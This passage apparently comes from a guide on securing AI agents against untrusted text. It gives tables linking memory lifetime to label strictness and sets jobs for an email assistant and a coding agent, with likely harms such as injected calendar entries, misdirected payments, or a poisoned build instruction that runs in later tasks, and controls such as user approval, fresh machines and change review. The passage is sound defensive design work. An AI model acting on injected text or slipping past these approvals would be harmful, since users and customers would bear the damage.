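| The full text, to decide what to do next | Let the agent read it, but hold its changes for review | Have the user approve each action, and keep secrets out of the session |

The lifetime of the memory determines how strict the labels have to be:

| How long the memory lasts | What to keep | When a label may become less strict |
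|---|---|---|
| One task | Nothing after the task ends | When a tested estimate finds no influence, if someone can undo the harm |
| One project | Labeled summaries and files, erased at the end | When the model writes the text again without the restricted source |
| Indefinitely | Short text entries with their origins | Only when the user or another trusted source decides, on record |

Applied to Maya's assistant and to an agent that works on software, these defaults give:

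| Job | Worst likely harm | Lifetime of memory | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a contract to Maya's manager | A colleague gets the wrong file | One task | Pass the file as a variable, and take the recipient from Maya's request |
| Add a meeting if an email asks for one | A false calendar entry | One task | Read only a yes or no, and invite nobody without Maya's approval |
| Pay an invoice | Lost money | Years, for the account number | Use a confirmed supplier list, and have Maya approve the account and amount |
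| Remember that Maya wants figures first | A badly ordered summary | Indefinitely | Save a note marked as coming from Maya |
| Fix a reported bug | A bad change in a test copy | One task | Use a fresh machine without secrets, and review the change before accepting it |
| Publish a new software version | Malicious code reaches customers | One task | Have a person approve the exact version |
| Remember how to build the software | A harmful command runs in every later task | Indefinitely | Keep the instructions with the code, and review every change to them |

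The assistant can work mostly from fixed sequences, so hiding untrusted text limits it relatively little. A coding agent has to read error messages and test results to choose its next edit, and some of that text may come from strangers. Hiding that text would stop most of the work, so the builder should restrict what the agent can change or send instead. A coding agent is also better suited to resets. The code repository can serve as Drexler's catalogue, since it keeps the finished work, records every change and lets a reviewer reject a bad one. The builder can erase everything else after each task.
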